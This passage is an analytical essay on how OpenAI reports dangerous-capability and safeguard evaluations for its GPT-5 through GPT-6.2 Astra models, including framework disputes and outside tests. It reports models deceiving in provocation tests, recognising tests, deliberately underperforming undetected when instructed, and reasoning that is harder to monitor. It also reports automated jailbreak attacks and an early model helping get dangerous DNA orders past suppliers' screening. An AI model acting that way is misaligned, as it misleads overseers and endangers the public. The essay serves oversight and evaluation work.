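Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never said outright that it had met the security standard. It wrote of "associated safeguards" and "safeguards consistent with High capability models", which may or may not include security. He also dismissed the ChatGPT Agent card's text on security as "one vacuous paragraph". This is a little harsh, since OpenAI names some of its methods, including controls on data leaving its systems and a programme against insider threats. But it gives no test results, and it reused the text almost word for word for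 GPT-5. OpenAI also promises public summaries of security audits in its framework, but neither card contains one. Stein-Perlman conceded that an explicit claim would add little, because the standard is so loose that nobody outside OpenAI could show the claim to be false.

In August he put OpenAI's security at "slightly above SL2". He called this a guess and didn't show how he reached it. The speaker in *Security* similarly estimated that most of the leading companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and noted that none of this is public.

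Stein-Perlman thinks SL3 is the appropriate level for models like these, because criminals could steal the weights and publish them. If his guess is right, a well-organised criminal group might have been able to get the model without its safeguards, however well those safeguards did in testing. He doesn't fault OpenAI for falling short of SL5, because although he writes that full assurance would require it, a company that adopted it alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

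### Misalignment: an unclear trigger

OpenAI's framework is unclear about whether OpenAI also needed safeguards against ChatGPT Agent causing harm on its own. The table of tracked categories requires them only for High capability in cybersecurity, and ChatGPT Agent was High only in biology. But another part of the framework discusses "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a severe threat, such as a cyberattack. That part lists a "potential response" of requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High in any tracked category.

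It isn't clear whether the word "potential" makes this optional, or whether the model must first show long-range autonomy. ChatGPT Agent was High in one category and OpenAI built it to act over many steps, so one could argue either way. In 2026, this ambiguity contributed to a dispute over another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

Tests of autonomy would have helped, because under the framework, one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment is to show that it lacks autonomous ability. Stein-Perlman found no such tests for ChatGPT Agent. He also found no tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, though OpenAI had run them on earlier models. ChatGPT Agent failed to complete simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Those attacks require many steps, so the failures are some evidence of limited autonomy, but OpenAI used them only to assess hacking.

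Outside groups partly filled the gap for GPT-5. METR evaluated the model for three weeks and estimated that it could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, succeeding half the time. The equivalent figure for o3 was an hour and a half. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could survive and spread on its own, sabotage AI development, or seriously mislead researchers about its abilities. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs designed to provoke deception, half of o3's rate.

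Apollo and METR both had reservations. Apollo found that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of a test, and did so less in runs where it deceived. Some of the good behaviour may therefore have come from the model recognising a test. METR pointed out that the risks it studied also arise when a company uses a model internally, so the best time to add protections would have passed before METR got access. OpenAI published these findings under AI self-improvement and under sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance in tests, but did not state whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment.

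### Compared with other companies

By late August, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Stein-Perlman compared the four in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He counted GPT-5 among the models concerned, although parts of the audit's website did not yet cover it. These are his judgements:

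| Company | Safeguards against misuse | Security | Plan for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four | Claims protection against organised criminals, which would be adequate if true, but excludes many insiders | Promises a detailed safety case later; does some good work already |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence | Says it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk; names no attackers | Ambiguous trigger; mixes reasonable and confused ways to show safety |
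| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Claims SL2, which is credible but too low | Good in the abstract; lacks detail |
| xAI | Mentions "filters" without explaining them | Claims to stop motivated attackers other than states, which is very implausible | Deeply confused |

Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI's evidence on misuse "decent" but says it falls short of a full, valid argument for safety. His reservation about Anthropic's security is that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it can stop, so no one can make even that kind of criticism of its security.

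Of the three risks, he worries least about misuse through a company's own service, because he thinks companies largely know how to prevent it and can stop offering a model widely if the harm becomes serious. He considers stolen weights and misaligned models much larger problems, and OpenAI had published the least about them.

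## Has OpenAI's reporting since closed the gaps?

OpenAI has closed some of the gaps. By September 2026, it was publishing the score on each biology test that it would count as a sign of High or Critical capability. It gave no such scores in its text on hacking or AI research, and it still said little about who could steal its models.

The ratings rose quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated a new family of models High in biology and in cybersecurity. In August, the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when the model was released on 3 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the model's ratings as Critical in cybersecurity,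 High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in self-improvement.

OpenAI therefore no longer argues that its best model falls below High in any category. The Critical levels in biology and self-improvement are the only ones it needs to argue the model doesn't reach, and everything else depends on safeguards. The table applies Stein-Perlman's five questions to the o3 and GPT-6 Astra cards.

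| Question | o3, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI give the results? | Yes, for most tests | Yes, including tests it is retiring |
| How do the results translate into risk? | "On the cusp" of High in biology, with no account of what would tip the balance | Names the obstacle to a weapon that each group of biology tests stands for; treats expert-level scores as High |
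| What result would change the rating? | No number | A number for every biology test; none in the text for hacking or AI research |
| Was the elicitation good? | Scores are a lower bound, by an unstated margin | The same, with much more effort on hacking |
| Does OpenAI show that it meets its own standard? | Argues that the model is below High | Reports tests of safeguards against misuse and misalignment, but no test results on theft |

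### Biology: thresholds with numbers

Like Stein-Perlman, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues asked for thresholds in STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests published in August 2025. Under the standard, companies should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they elicited the model's ability, how humans performed on it, and how they interpreted the results. OpenAI's 2026 reporting on biology covers much of this.

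| Test for High | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for tacit knowledge is the experts' consensus score, and the other three thresholds are the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In 2025 OpenAI called the same 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus score, and it doesn't explain the new label. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High, but said laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

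OpenAI now runs the virology test in SecureBio's recommended format instead of the easier one in the o3 card. o3, which OpenAI rated below High, scored between 42% and 44% in the recommended format, well above the 31% threshold OpenAI uses today. Applying that threshold to o3 might not have changed its rating, since this was one test out of four, but OpenAI would have needed to explain the result.

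The last column adjusts for refusals, a newer problem. GPT-6 Astra refuses many of the questions, which hides its ability, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, this adds 16 correct answers. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or about 86%, also above the threshold.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, three of them new and based on unpublished data. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a test about engineered versions of a virus used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test about mutations in a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

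OpenAI's reasoning about the protein test resembles Righetti's rule, which gives weight to a clear failure on an easier task. The model gets the measurements for about half the mutations and must predict the rest, which is easier than designing something new, so OpenAI argues that a low score may indicate limited ability. This is a better argument than any in the o3 card, though OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they were hard to set. To set them for the three new tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

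All four tests concern design, but a model can also reach Critical by carrying out the whole production cycle without human help. OpenAI addressed part of this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Stephen Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research, in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further instructions. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result.

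The contents list of the GPT-6.2 card separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". This helps because readers of the 2025 cards often couldn't tell which results had mattered. It also lets OpenAI publish a striking result without having said beforehand what it would do about it.

OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI reasonably withheld the details as too dangerous to publish, but two people's judgment of undisclosed conversations is weak evidence.

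### AI research: the missing number again

The evidence on self-improvement has the same fault Stein-Perlman found in the hacking results for deep research. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model solved 32 of them (78%). OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but didn't give the threshold in the text.

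Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. Without the number, nobody outside the company could have seen in September how close the previous model was to that rating. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the new rating "rather than dodging", but he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with it to be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI's other tests in this category suit a model that works on its own for hours. In one, the model gets a graphics processor and an internet connection and has to improve a small open-source language model. The full test allows ten hours, but OpenAI's version allows five. The shorter limit makes the test cheaper but could lower the score, and OpenAI doesn't report how much difference it makes.

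### Was the model doing its best?

OpenAI repeats in the GPT-6 Astra card that its results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and again doesn't estimate how far those capabilities might exceed the results. Some results suggest that the difference could matter. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Random guessing would score about 20%.

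The models weren't told that only one candidate was correct, which may explain why they did worse than chance. If so, a score of zero is weak evidence about their knowledge of proteins. OpenAI disclosed another defect. A label left in the test software let some earlier versions of the model work out that there was a single answer. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, because an outsider who saw only the scores could not have found it.

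A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. It had also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform undetected when instructed to. This weakens any argument that a low score proves inability, and Mowshowitz said he worried about it when reading the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the finding doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra held back in the capability tests, where nobody gave it that instruction.

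### Hacking: a Critical rating

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability far more seriously than o3's. It retired the capture-the-flag puzzles because the newest models had largely solved them, and its experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. The model could use the web and up to 64 helper agents.

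After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on the browser. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked the model to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers.

This is direct evidence for a Critical rating, so the lack of a numerical threshold matters less here. A company also has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. The outside evidence was a little weaker. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI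 gave more weight to its own, more alarming result.

### Misuse: what it takes to break the safeguards

Stein-Perlman had complained that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities testers found without showing how hard it would be to find more. OpenAI now tests this more directly. In one test, an automated attacker converses with the model and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if it stays safe through every attempt in a series. This measures how well the model withstands repeated attempts, which a simple average would not show.

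OpenAI also collected prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Without a monitor, GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2% of the prompts about the most severe biological risks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. The comparison exaggerates the progress, since the attackers had designed the prompts to beat models like GPT-5.6 Sol. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-6 Astra's training, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

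Four private companies tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and it added protections against them. One measured part of those searches used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. This gives some idea of the effort, though OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which an attacker can't. OpenAI still doesn't report how fast it patches a jailbreak or how often banned users come back.

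The improvement also did not last. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the new models and responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

### Misalignment: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The framework's unclear trigger for safeguards against misalignment became a legal question in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework requires, and had therefore broken California's SB 53. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

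OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and it believed this model lacked the autonomy. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project reads the framework's table more accurately. The table requires the safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI can point to the separate passage on long-range autonomy, which is vague enough to support its account. The claim that OpenAI broke the law is an allegation, not a finding, and only California's attorney general can sue under that law. But the dispute shows that Stein-Perlman's complaints about wording mattered in practice, because vague rules are easier to comply with and harder to enforce once a law requires a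 company to follow its own rules.

OpenAI stated that its framework required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even for use inside the company. It cited both the model's hacking ability and its ability to act autonomously, so the statement doesn't make clear what the framework requires for a model that has only the hacking ability.

The safeguards are much more extensive than anything OpenAI described for ChatGPT Agent. A model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, which addresses METR's point that protections should come before internal use. An automated monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply. It extended a similar monitor to outside customers, but that monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces and can't automatically pause some requests on another.

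OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had already reported in the card that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, even though it was relying more heavily on monitoring.

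### Security and the final decision

OpenAI's evidence on theft of model weights has improved least. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it describes encrypted copies of the model, tighter access, better isolation of risky research, and continuous automated testing of the barriers around it. These measures are more specific than those it named in 2025, but OpenAI still doesn't say which attackers they should stop, and it publishes no results from the tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the measures would stop a criminal group, let alone a state, from stealing the weights.

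This matters more at the new ratings. The 2025 framework requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra is. At a Critical rating, OpenAI must also specify a Critical standard before it continues development. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI lists what it has done and reports that its leadership found the safeguards sufficient for release, but it doesn't set out a Critical standard that others could use to check that decision.

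The published section on safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, so outsiders depend on the judgement of the section's writers and reviewers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

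### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The most informative outside check in biology is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

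SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different protections. One version had no biological safeguards. Another kept the model's trained refusals but ran without the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology. Others had the full protections that customers would get. This let SecureBio measure the model's ability separately from its safeguards and see which layer of safeguards was blocking dangerous answers.

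It found mixed changes in ability and no sudden jump. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert average. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens and worse on two others.

The more important result came when SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which reduces the immediate risk but could still teach the user a method that works on harmful sequences.

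SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full protections had refused every request throughout because their classifiers blocked them. Customers would have been protected even without the fix, unless someone bypassed the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted user.

OpenAI made the fix after seeing the preliminary findings, and SecureBio checked it on the same benchmark, so the perfect score doesn't establish that the new version would refuse related requests of other kinds. SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra was broader. With safeguards on, that model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.
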